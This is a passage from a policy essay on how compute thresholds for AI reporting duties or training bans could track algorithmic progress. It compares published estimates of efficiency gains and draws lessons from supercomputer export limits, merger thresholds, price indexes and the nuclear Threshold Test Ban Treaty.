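The threshold for a reporting duty should mostly follow the frontier. The duty is meant to tell the government about new capabilities early, and these will usually appear first in the largest models. Officials also learn from these models what smaller developers will be able to do in a year or two. Following the frontier keeps the number of reports steady and spares universities from having to file them. Mistakes in setting the threshold do fairly little harm, because the government can still ask about a worrying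 model below it. But the threshold shouldn't rise automatically with the largest run. Before raising it, regulators should test recent models just above the existing threshold, since results from two years earlier are a poor guide to what current methods can achieve with the same compute.

A threshold for banning training should track a fixed level of capability. If a model is dangerous enough to ban, it doesn't become acceptable because somebody has built a stronger one, and a government can't reliably undo the training once it has happened.

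A frontier-based ban would also have odd results. Suppose a treaty prohibits runs larger than a tenth of the largest run. If "the largest run" means the largest ever, no lawful run can exceed that record, so the threshold never moves. If it means the largest in the previous year, the threshold falls at least tenfold every year, regardless of algorithmic progress.

Risk should be a reason for officials to depart from either rule. If the threshold triggers a reporting duty, they can do so freely, because a wrong guess about society's defences would do little harm. If it triggers a ban, anyone who wants to stop the threshold falling should have to show that the defences exist and work. Even then, the ban can last only as long as inspectors can find the chips that people would need to break it.

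## Whether algorithmic progress can be measured well enough for a formula

A threshold that follows a fixed capability has to fall as fast as training methods improve, so the people drafting a formula need to know that rate. The examples so far have mostly assumed a threefold gain each year. This is close to the best-known estimate, which covers 2012 to 2023, but researchers who studied newer models or measured progress differently have estimated annual gains from 1.6-fold to sixtyfold. Nearly all of them think progress is fast, but a formula needs a more precise rate because any error in it is squared after two years of updates and cubed after three.

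### Two ways to estimate a rate

Researchers usually infer algorithmic progress from existing models, because they can't go back and train GPT-4 with the methods of 2018. One way is to pick a level of performance, find each model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fit a line through those models. If the least compute needed to reach some test score fell from 10^24 FLOP one year to 2 × 10^23 the next, efficiency grew fivefold. The method is easy to follow, but only a few models set a record for a given score, and one unusual model can change the slope of the line.

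The other way is to fit one equation to many models at once, as Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They took a scaling law and added time to it. In simplified notation,

L = A / (N × gᵗ)^α + B / (D × hᵗ)^β

where L is the model's loss, N its number of parameters, D its number of training tokens and t the years since a reference date. A, B, α and β describe how loss falls as models and datasets grow. The new terms, g and h, are the yearly improvements in how much a developer gets out of each parameter and each token. If g is 1.5, a model with a billion parameters performs a year later as though it had 1.5 billion. Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, the yearly gain in compute efficiency is g × h.

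Ho and colleagues collected more than 400 language models and had enough information to use about 231 of them, dating from 2012 to 2023. Researchers had tested each model on how well it predicted text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. The team compared around 90 versions of the equation and chose one that gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of 2.7 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. Pooling the ten best versions hardly changed the central estimate but widened the interval to between 1.5 and 17.6 months.

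This is a good estimate of a long trend, but an index needs yearly figures, and Ho and colleagues warn that their equation can't give reliable estimates over short periods. They also had trouble separating the effects of better methods from those of bigger training runs, because developers tended to adopt both at once. Their rate implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but their data don't directly show a gain of even 10,000-fold.

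Ho has since raised a further problem, in a 2026 Epoch AI review that gives its author's own views, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The equation assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods on a given date, which is plainly false. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

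### Gains that depend on scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* investigates where the 22,000-fold gain came from. In one set of experiments, the researchers changed the components of a small language model and measured how much more compute the older versions needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements gave less than a twofold gain, and because their effects overlapped, together they gave a 7.9-fold gain instead of the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate gains. Even after adding estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, the researchers could explain less than a hundredfold gain in small models.

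Larger models account for most of the rest. The researchers compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design for language models. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. Extrapolating to 2023 compute levels, the researchers estimated that switching to the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. A later correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training text contributed another factor of 3.7, and everything else contributed 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

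If this is right, much of what looks like steady invention came from a couple of old ideas that became more useful as companies spent more. The measured rate then depends on the model chosen for comparison. Suppose a company trains larger and larger mixture-of-experts models, a type of transformer that uses only part of its network for each token. The company's efficiency grows by 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, but doesn't grow at all when measured against an ordinary transformer, over which it has a constant twofold advantage. After two years, an index using the first comparison would cut a threshold of 10^25 to 3.8 × 10^24, while one using the second would leave it unchanged. Legislators would have to write such a choice into the law, and few would know they were making it.

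The finding matters most for a ban. Using figures from an earlier version of the same research, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months if nobody had been able to train with more than 10^18 FLOP, compared with every 7 months for developers whose training runs kept growing. After two years, the threshold equivalent to the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP would fall to 2.8 × 10^23 at the slower rate and 9.3 × 10^22 at the faster one. A hard cap on training would therefore stay effective for longer than the usual estimates suggest, and governments would have less need to restrict research.

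That is encouraging for supporters of a treaty, but the evidence is limited. The largest models in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a modern frontier model. Epoch AI notes that the earlier version extrapolated its results across about five orders of magnitude of compute. The research also stops at 2023 and omits the training that produces reasoning models. Forethought suspects, without conclusive evidence, that such training also works better at larger scale.

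Some improvements do help at every scale. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, describes tests in which three such improvements together gave a 3.5-fold gain on a model of 165 million parameters. Josephson thinks such improvements make regulatory thresholds harder to define, because capabilities can keep rising below the threshold. The larger, scale-dependent gains can also appear below it. DeepSeek used well under 10^25 FLOP for V3, and most of the methods that saved compute work best at scale. The final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with about 31 million hours on better chips for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

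### Estimates from benchmarks

Regulators care about what models can do, and how well they predict Wikipedia text is a poor measure of that. Benchmarks measure it more directly, but models reach near-top scores on most of them within a year or two, which is too short to establish a trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* addresses this by combining 38 benchmarks into one scale, using results from 179 models. If a model has been tested on both an old benchmark and a new one, its scores show how much harder the new one is. Models that were never tested on the same benchmark can then be ranked together.

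The researchers next related capability to compute with a simple equation:

capability = k × log(compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of a developer's methods. The estimates of k come from families of models trained with the same recipe at different sizes, and the growth rate of b comes from the most capable models. With an average k of 0.168 and a rise in b of 0.297 a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

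Only three families had enough data, all of them Llama models from Meta, with four models in each. The first two families give rates of fivefold and fourfold a year, and the third gives twentyfold. Allowing for statistical error, the estimates range from no progress to fiftyfold. The researchers were suspicious of the third family but found no good reason to exclude it. An official index built this way could change by a factor of four or five depending on whether it included those four models.

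In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher, who co-wrote the MIRI draft treaty, used a simpler method to estimate catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed for a capability that somebody has already reached. For models from 2023 to 2025, Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on a ten-benchmark index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, then drew a line for each level of the index. The slopes ranged from about twofold to almost 30,000-fold a year. Their subjectively weighted average was 57-fold, which Scher rounds to 60, and the median was 16-fold.

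As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about an eleventh of the training compute. At that pace, training efficiency would grow more than 45-fold in a year. But the newer model reasons at length before answering, so it generates many more tokens, and the extra compute this takes each time someone uses the model offsets some of the savings in training.

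Scher acknowledges other weaknesses in the method. It selects the model with the least compute at each level, so a model whose compute is understated is likely to set the trend. An early version of the analysis gave an estimate of 200-fold a year, partly because of database errors. The compute figures mostly leave out post-training. The index also includes recent tests of skills that developers weren't training for in 2023, which makes older models look worse.

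A commenter on the post argued that the result came mainly from Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher removed both models and got a weighted average of 44-fold, with the median still at 16. The commenter withdrew that objection but still thought the method overstated progress, because developers increasingly tune their models for benchmarks and because test questions leak into training data. Even so, the commenter agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up progress. Scher's best guess, which takes other evidence into account, is twentyfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

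Epoch AI's review estimates algorithmic progress across all stages of training at tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and adds that the answer might change from day to day. In one of its examples, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the compute, which converts to an implausible annual gain of more than 200 million-fold. In a less extreme example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did much better than GPT-3 on a general-knowledge test after a similar amount of training compute, which works out at between two- and fivefold a year.

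### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as training. Ho and colleagues measured only pre-training, while the newer benchmark studies also capture part of post-training, which has become important. Post-training improved early reasoning models' results on some science and mathematics tests about as much as a tenfold increase in compute would have. But companies publish so little about the compute they use for post-training that Epoch AI sees no reliable way to work out a trend.

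The estimates also differ in how they treat distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes models known to be distilled, because part of their ability came from compute used to train another model. Scher includes them because developers will go on using existing models to train new ones. Scher's approach is better suited to a threshold meant to slow the spread of a capability, since a model with that capability is no less dangerous if it was distilled. But the resulting rate only holds while developers have access to suitable teachers. A treaty that stopped anyone from training stronger models would limit how far distillation could raise capabilities.

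Better data may account for more of the gains than better algorithms do. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with every combination of published training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. With both together, efficiency grew 1.57-fold a year, well below Ho and colleagues' rate. Patel and Han used at most 10^19 FLOP per run, so they would have missed gains that appear only in large models, and they didn't test synthetic data. They also suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because large ones have the capacity to learn from messier text.

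Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, had made a similar argument, while noting that changes to model design and training algorithms were beginning to contribute more. A threshold formula can account for past gains without identifying their cause, since better text also reduces the compute a developer needs. But the cause affects how long the gains will continue. Most of the collections that Patel and Han tested were selected from the same archive of web pages, and developers can improve a fixed stock of text only so much.

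The figure of threefold a year is less secure than its repetition suggests. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of the halving time: eight months from Ho and colleagues' study of pre-training, six months from a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and seven and a half months from *The Price of Progress* (2025). The last of these studies the price of running models on benchmarks, which has fallen five- to tenfold a year, or about threefold after adjusting for competition and cheaper hardware. A drop in that price may have little to do with the compute needed to train a model, so the three figures don't confirm one another.

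### What the disagreement does to a threshold

Suppose a law starts with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and divides it each year by an assumed rate of algorithmic progress. If that rate is threefold a year, the threshold after two years is 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. If it is sixtyfold, the threshold is 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP, which is 400 times lower. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a training run of 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP costs about $780,000 and one of 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP costs about $2,000. The European Commission's example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters, which took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, would be far below the threshold at the threefold rate but 27 times the threshold at the sixtyfold rate.

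Each estimate carries its own uncertainty into the result:

| Source | Yearly gain | 10^25 after two years | Range after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57 times | 4.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^24 to 4.5 × 10^24 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.1 times | 2.3 × 10^24 | None given |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7 times | 1.4 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 to 3.1 × 10^24 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times | 2.8 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^21 to 10^25 |
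| Epoch AI | 10 times | 10^23 | 4 × 10^21 to 2.5 × 10^24 |
| Scher, for MIRI | 20 times | 2.5 × 10^22 | 2.5 × 10^20 to 2.5 × 10^24 |

The ranges aren't strictly comparable, because some are 95% intervals, others are 80% intervals, and Patel and Han's is narrower still. The last two rows are also personal judgements. But the two ends of Ho and colleagues' published interval give thresholds that differ by a factor of 13. Epoch AI reports a wider interval for the same study, 1.5- to 64-fold a year, recalculated with newer data. Its ends give thresholds of 4.4 × 10^24 and 2.4 × 10^21, which differ by a factor of about 1,800.

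To keep a threshold within a factor of two of its correct value for two years, drafters would have to know the annual rate of algorithmic progress to within a factor of 1.4. If the true rate were threefold, any estimate between 2.1 and 4.2 would be accurate enough. Ho and colleagues' central estimate for pre-training could well be that accurate, but nobody can show that it is, and newer evidence on catch-up suggests it is too low for the capabilities a regulator would want to track.

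Measuring progress every year would be better than fixing a rate in advance, but whoever compiles the measurements would still have to choose between methods, and small choices have large effects. In Scher's data, using the weighted average instead of the median makes the threshold about thirteen times lower after two years.

A cap makes the disagreement matter much less. If the threshold can fall by at most half each year, it reaches 2.5 × 10^24 after two years at every central rate in the table except Patel and Han's. But a fixed schedule that halved the threshold every year would give almost the same result, because the cap would determine nearly every cut. An index would be useful only for showing when progress had slowed to less than twofold a year.

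### Whether the rate will stay the same

A formula with a fixed rate also assumes that progress will continue at its past pace. That assumption was reasonable for the years Ho and colleagues studied. They compared rates before and after several dates and found one marked difference, around the start of 2017, the year researchers introduced the transformer. Otherwise they saw no strong evidence of a sharp acceleration, although their data could have missed a small one.

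*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that the capabilities of the best models rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, at 0.69 units a year instead of 0.35. If compute kept growing at its old pace and better methods produced all of the difference, the equation above implies that efficiency grew about seven times as much each year as before. Some of the improvement may have come from letting models reason for longer, which the equation doesn't include.

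*METR Time Horizons* describes a similar change in the time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests advanced models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete, judged by how long the task takes a person. The time horizons of leading models grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year by early 2026. The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once training by reward uses a sizeable share of companies' compute and can no longer be expanded so easily. Time horizons measure capability, so they reflect larger training runs as well as better methods, but a formula that set a threefold annual rate in 2023 would have looked doubtful within two years.

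AI systems now do some of the research that improves training methods, which could make past rates an even worse guide to future progress. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI published an account of how AI was speeding up its research, and that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Two months later, in *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents had completed 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

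Google DeepMind has given mixed evidence on whether AI is speeding up its progress. In October it reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. In their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.

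Faster research doesn't directly reduce the compute needed for training. If the largest efficiency gains appear only in large training runs, AI researchers will need the compute to find and use them, however quickly they come up with ideas. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of training data would slow an acceleration without preventing it. In Epoch AI's review, Ho expects compute to slow progress but still gives about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in one year once AI has automated AI research. An efficiency index would then cut a threshold from 10^25 to 10^20 FLOP in one annual update, and a single A100 chip can perform 10^20 FLOP in about four days.

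Much smaller changes would also make a fixed rate inaccurate. If efficiency tripled in the first year and grew ninefold in the second, a formula based on threefold growth a year would leave the threshold three times too high. Drafters could add a clause that triggered a review whenever progress sped up. In simulations, the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* detected a doubling in the pace of capability growth within two or three months under realistic conditions, but it also raised false alarms in 38% of simulations with no change in pace. That many false alarms would be tolerable if the clause only required a meeting, but much less so if it changed the threshold automatically.

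### Effective compute as a legal measure

Heim and Koessler advised regulators in 2024 not to use effective compute, partly because of uncertainty about the rate of algorithmic progress. They also argued that effective compute tracks risk only as well as the performance measure used to calculate it. If that measure is loss, effective compute is no more closely related to real-world danger than training compute is, though it may look more sophisticated. If the measure is a benchmark, effective compute shares the benchmark's flaws. Scores depend, for example, on how testers phrase the questions and whether they let the model reason before it answers.

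They also worried that a number combining compute and capability would seem like a complete measure of risk, and that officials would stop looking for dangers it left out. But they saw one advantage in a threshold based on effective compute, which would probably need updating less often than one in ordinary FLOP because the measure already accounts for better methods.

Epoch AI now maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is close to the basket of benchmarks that Heim and Koessler imagined. The index uses the approach from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and Epoch AI continuously adds new results. On 4 November 2026, Epoch AI moved the index to a Bayesian model, which gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

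The change improves the index as a research tool, but if a statute had tied a threshold to the index, the change could have altered some companies' legal duties even though their models stayed the same. Such a statute would have to specify whether the compiler may revise past values and which version applies to a training run that has already begun. The improved capability scale measures what models can do, so converting it into a rate of efficiency still requires reliable figures for their training compute.

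An index for the whole field doesn't require forecasting how individual models will perform, but choosing benchmarks and preventing gaming remain problems. The lack of data on post-training is a bigger problem than it was in 2024, because more of the progress now happens there. California and the EU already require developers to count post-training compute, so companies covered by those laws should have the figures. If regulators collected these figures in a standard form and shared them with researchers, even confidentially, estimates of progress could cover all of training.

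## How formulas and negotiated limits have kept pace in other fields

No government has yet changed an AI compute threshold by formula or by treaty, so evidence on how either would work has to come from other fields. The closest case is the American limit on computer exports, which officials raised repeatedly throughout the 1990s as ordinary chips kept exceeding it.

### Supercomputer exports

In 1992 an American company needed a licence to export any computer faster than 195 MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. This unit measures a machine's speed, whereas training compute is a total. The government mainly wanted to keep fast machines away from foreign weapons designers. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, written for Congress's research service, trace the later values. These are the limits for civilian buyers in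 countries such as China and Russia:

| Date | Limit in MTOPS | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 times |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 times |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 times |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 times |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 times |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3 times |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 times |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, or about one doubling a year on average. But it stayed the same for three and a half years, and then officials raised it five times in two and a half years.

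Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), compared the limits with the chips on sale in October 1999. According to its report *Export Controls* (1999), a single Motorola G4 processor ran at 2,469 MTOPS and an AMD Athlon at 2,130, so both exceeded the separate limit of 2,000 that still applied to military buyers. Officials also handled many fairly ordinary machines. Between November 1997 and August 1999, they approved 4,092 computers for export to sensitive countries, of which only 141 had needed a licence.

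Congress had added its own delay. Under a 1997 law, exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before shipping a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to these countries. The President could raise that level, but only after sending Congress a justification and waiting 180 days. In October 2000 Congress cut the wait to 60 days. The President had reported a new level of 28,000 MTOPS in August, under the 180-day wait, and it took effect on 26 February 2001, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000). The next level, 85,000 MTOPS, had only the 60-day wait and took effect 22 days later, on 20 March, according to the Federal Register (2001).

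If computer speed doubles every year, it grows 1.4-fold in 180 days and 11-fold in three and a half years, so most of the lag came from officials not starting a revision. The same would be true of AI. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, it grows 1.7-fold in 180 days and 47-fold in three and a half years.

When officials did act, they relied on the industry's forecasts. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) explains that they chose a limit of 28,000 MTOPS because manufacturers expected a 26,000-MTOPS machine to be widely available in early 2001. They later raised it to 190,000 because manufacturers expected servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors to be common by early 2002. For GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), auditors contacted the ten companies that were supposed to be selling these servers and found that only Unisys was making them. After years of being too low, the limit was now too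 high for the market it was supposed to reflect. The Commerce Department had not formally studied foreign supply because, its officials said, industry had made its case informally.

It also covered only single machines. By 1999, people had linked readily available computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit officials set the following year. Developers who split a training run across several small sites would pose a similar problem for a limit on AI chips.

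The United States also had to persuade other countries to raise their limits. It had coordinated supercomputer exports with Japan since 1984, but in 1993 it raised its limit to 2,000 MTOPS on its own. Japan protested and raised its limit only to 1,500. In 2002 the United States again acted alone, while the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum of 33 countries that agreed export limits by consensus, stayed at 28,000. State Department officials feared that this would make later agreements harder, but the members accepted 190,000 that December, and the United States updated its own control list to match a year later, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003). The United States could act before the other members agreed because Wassenaar's limits are voluntary. Under a binding treaty on AI training, a state that did the same would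 be in breach.

### Replacing the unit

In 1995, a study for the Commerce and Defense Departments called MTOPS a poor basis for export controls. The unit counted short, simple operations that cheap multimedia chips performed in bulk, so it could overstate an ordinary computer's scientific computing power by up to a factor of two. Officials considered alternatives from 1999, but some were hard to define and others required manufacturers' confidential data. Wassenaar's members agreed on a replacement in December 2005, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) added it to American rules the following April.

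The new unit, the weighted teraflop, counts only high-precision arithmetic. Its formula multiplies a computer's peak speed by 0.9 if the machine uses vector processors, which suit scientific work, and by 0.3 if it doesn't. The limit of 0.75 therefore allowed machines without vector processors up to 2.5 trillion operations a second, but vector machines only 0.83 trillion. While making the change, the bureau found a 500 MTOPS figure in its licence-processing rules that officials had "repeatedly overlooked" as they raised the main limit to 190,000.

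The replacement unit reached American rules more than ten years after the 1995 study, although even the old unit's defenders admitted it was imperfect. Regulators who start with FLOP and plan to switch to effective compute later should expect a long wait. Updates were still slow under the better unit. Wassenaar agreed to a higher level in December 2009, but the President didn't report it to Congress until February 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

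Every change in the table above was an increase, and manufacturers had wanted the limit higher. Officials were keeping up with what anyone could already buy, much as the 2025 AI Diffusion rule would have kept up with the best open-weight model. A compute threshold that marks a fixed capability has to fall as algorithms improve, which the companies that know most about the technology don't want. The export limits are good evidence that discretion produces long gaps and sudden jumps, but we can infer little from them about whether officials would cut a limit every year.

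### Merger thresholds tied to national output

Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the competition authorities and wait before completing it. Congress set the main threshold at $15 million in 1976 and left it there for 24 years. During the merger boom of the 1990s, annual filings rose from 1,589 in fiscal 1992 to 4,926 in fiscal 2000. Congress then raised the threshold to $50 million from February 2001, and required the Federal Trade Commission to adjust it every year from fiscal 2005 in line with gross national product.

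The formula has worked smoothly. The Federal Trade Commission's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026), a two-page notice, raised the threshold to $133.9 million, effective a month after publication. The formula can also tighten the rule by lowering the threshold. The National Law Review's *FTC Lowers Reporting Thresholds for Mergers & Acquisitions* (2021) reports that the threshold fell from $94 million to $92 million after output shrank in the pandemic, and that the commissioners approved the notice 5–0. The threshold had fallen only once before, in 2010, according to Foley & Lardner's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Thresholds Adjust Downward for Just Second Time Ever* (2021).

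Two of the commissioners complained at the time that filings had doubled in ten years while their staff had hardly grown. Indexing the threshold to national output keeps it at a constant share of the economy but doesn't keep the workload constant. An AI efficiency index would have the same limitation, probably to a greater degree, because a falling threshold covers more models each year.

Wollmann (2019) found in *Stealth Consolidation* that after the threshold jumped to $50 million in 2001, investigations of the newly exempt mergers fell almost to zero, while mergers between competitors rose sharply. Almost all of the increase came from companies responding to the weaker scrutiny. AI developers may likewise plan more training runs just under a threshold once they know where it is. A formula wouldn't prevent that, since developers could use it to estimate the threshold years ahead.

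### An index with a known bias

Official statistics can be wrong for a long time. The consumer price index determines yearly increases in Social Security pensions and, until 2018, also determined the adjustment to income-tax brackets. In 1995 the Senate Finance Committee asked five economists, led by Michael Boskin, to check it. In December 1996 the Boskin Commission concluded that the index was overstating the rise in the cost of living by about 1.1 percentage points a year (plausible range 0.8 to 1.6). Inflation was then measured at about 3%, so roughly a third of it may have been error. The commission estimated that the bias would add $691 billion to the national debt by 2006.

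More than half of the price index's error came from how it handled new products and improvements in quality. Mobile phones, for example, entered the index only in 1998, about fifteen years after they went on sale. The rest arose mostly because the index didn't fully account for shoppers switching to cheaper goods when prices change. An efficiency index designed around pre-training could miss post-training, much as the price index missed mobile phones.

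The statisticians fixed part of the problem in 1999 with a new formula for averaging prices. Congress didn't move tax brackets to an index that allows for more switching between goods until it passed a law in December 2017, and it left the pension formula alone. Proving an error in an index isn't enough to remove it once people benefit from it. In this case, pensioners would have lost money from a correction, and few legislators wanted to explain that to them.

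### Coal and gas contracts

Companies also have to choose between a formula and renegotiation when they set prices in long-term contracts. Paul Joskow, in *Price Adjustment in Long-Term Contracts* (1988), studied contracts between coal mines and American power companies, some of which ran for decades. Most set a base price and then adjusted it using indexes of mining costs, such as wages and materials. This made sense for a power station built next to a mine, because it had few other suppliers and would have been in a weak position if it had to bargain every year. But the formulas followed mining costs rather than market prices, so when coal became cheaper in the 1980s, many power companies went on paying the higher contract price.

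Keith Crocker and Scott Masten compared formulas with renegotiation in natural gas contracts in *Pretia ex Machina?* (1991). Renegotiation costs more because either side can hold out for better terms, but it lets the parties respond to changes that no formula anticipated. Gas producers and pipeline companies were more likely to choose renegotiation when contracts were longer and future conditions were harder to predict.

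This seems to favour renegotiation for AI, where even the current rate of progress is uncertain, but gas contracts are only a partial guide to agreements between states. A pipeline company and a gas producer both want the gas to flow, and either can sue if the other breaks the contract. No court can compel rival states, and one of them may be happy for a limit to become outdated. Renegotiation between states therefore has the same drawbacks and is less likely to succeed.

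### Why legislators index, and why they interfere

In *Automatic Government* (1988), the political scientist R. Kent Weaver argues that Congress sometimes adopts indexing because legislators care more about avoiding blame than about the thanks they may get from voters for granting increases themselves. A formula spares them from having to vote on unpopular changes. Some also support indexing because they expect it to cost less than the increases their colleagues would otherwise vote for.

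Social Security fits this account. Congress raised pensions by 15% in 1970, 10% in 1971 and 20% in 1972, and conservatives came to see indexing as a way to restrain such increases. The 1972 law made increases automatic from 1975, but it mistakenly compensated future pensioners twice for inflation, which Congress corrected in 1977. In 1983, with the pension fund almost empty, Congress delayed that year's increase by six months but again kept increases automatic.

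A 1989 law gives members of Congress an automatic pay rise each year unless Congress votes against it. Members blocked every rise from 2010 to 2025 because letting one take effect would have attracted blame.

Legislators could well suspend an AI threshold that fell every year, too. It would burden a small number of rich companies, which would complain loudly, while the public might not notice the benefit. Legislators might like the formula when they passed it, since it would spare them technical arguments, and then suspend it the first time it applied to an important domestic company. A treaty would make suspension harder, because a government would have to break a promise to another state.

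### A number that stayed fixed

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. The two governments argued about how to measure a test's yield rather than about the limit, which has never changed and hasn't needed to, because a kiloton is always the same amount of explosive energy.

American scientists estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves, using a relationship based largely on explosions in Nevada. The rock under the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, carries these waves better, so an explosion there registers as larger than the same explosion in Nevada. Seismic magnitude rises by only about 0.75 when the explosive yield grows tenfold, so an uncorrected magnitude difference of 0.2 between the sites makes a legal test of 150 kilotons look like an illegal one of about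 280.

From 1984 the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, though many seismologists thought the accusation was wrong. In 1988 the two countries jointly measured one explosion at each side's test site. They agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty came into force that December, more than sixteen years after they signed it. Both had said in 1976 that they would respect the limit until the treaty took effect.

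So a fixed number doesn't prevent disputes, even when its meaning is stable. Under an indexed AI limit, states could dispute measurements of both the compute used in a training run and the efficiency of current methods. The 1988 experiment is a more hopeful precedent, because results that both sides had obtained were much harder for either to dismiss.

### Speed, error and durability

Formulas updated limits faster than negotiation did. The merger threshold has changed every year since 2005, under presidents of both parties, whereas the export limit changed only when officials in Washington decided to start a revision. But the formulas also had slower change to track. The merger threshold has grown 2.7-fold in 22 annual adjustments, or about 4.6% a year. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, it grows 2.7-fold in eleven months.

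The errors differ even more. The bias that Boskin's economists argued over, 1.1 percentage points a year, adds up to about 12% after a decade. For an AI index, the two ends of Ho and colleagues' published interval for algorithmic progress produce thresholds that differ roughly tenfold after only two years.

It is risky to infer from pensions and mergers that an AI formula would last politically. Those formulas survived partly because no single adjustment hurt anyone very much, whereas an uncapped efficiency index could cut a compute threshold by two thirds in a year. The export limit did move quickly, but officials chose each new value, and the changes suited the industry. None of these cases involves a formula that imposed large new burdens on powerful companies every year. Capping an AI index's changes at a few per cent a year would make it resemble the merger threshold, but the index would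 then be far too slow to follow algorithmic progress.

The older formulas also relied on established statistics. The government had published a consumer price index for about half a century when Congress tied pensions to it, and had published estimates of national output for even longer when Congress tied merger thresholds to them. Ho and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress in language models dates from 2024, and by 2026 researchers were disputing its basic assumptions.

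## Who should calculate and audit the index

Government statisticians calculate national output largely from tax records and surveys, many of which companies must by law answer. Whoever calculated an index of algorithmic efficiency would get much of the data from a few AI developers, and the index would determine which of those developers' models the law covered.

### What the index body would need to know

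To find out whether training has become three times as efficient, the body needs to compare the compute used to train an old model and a new one that perform equally well. This requires test results that are comparable from year to year. The body also needs to know how developers trained the models, because a new model may have needed less compute only because it was trained on a stronger model's outputs or on the test questions.

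Compute is the easiest of these to obtain, but Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that there was no standard method for measuring it. An error within the EU's 30% tolerance hardly matters for deciding whether a model is above 10^25 FLOP, but an index divides one compute figure by another, so the errors in the two can compound. If the old model's figure is 30% too high and the new one's is 30% too low, a threefold gain looks like a 5.6-fold one.

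Training methods are much harder to find out about. A cloud provider can confirm how many chips a customer used, but it can't tell an auditor why the customer needed so few. An index body that collected every developer's secret methods would also be an obvious target for spies, and a leak would speed up the algorithmic progress the index is meant to measure.

### Who gains from a wrong number

When a threshold falls as efficiency rises, a developer just below it benefits from hiding efficiency improvements. The developer can keep new methods to itself, overstate the compute it used or let its model do badly on the official tests.

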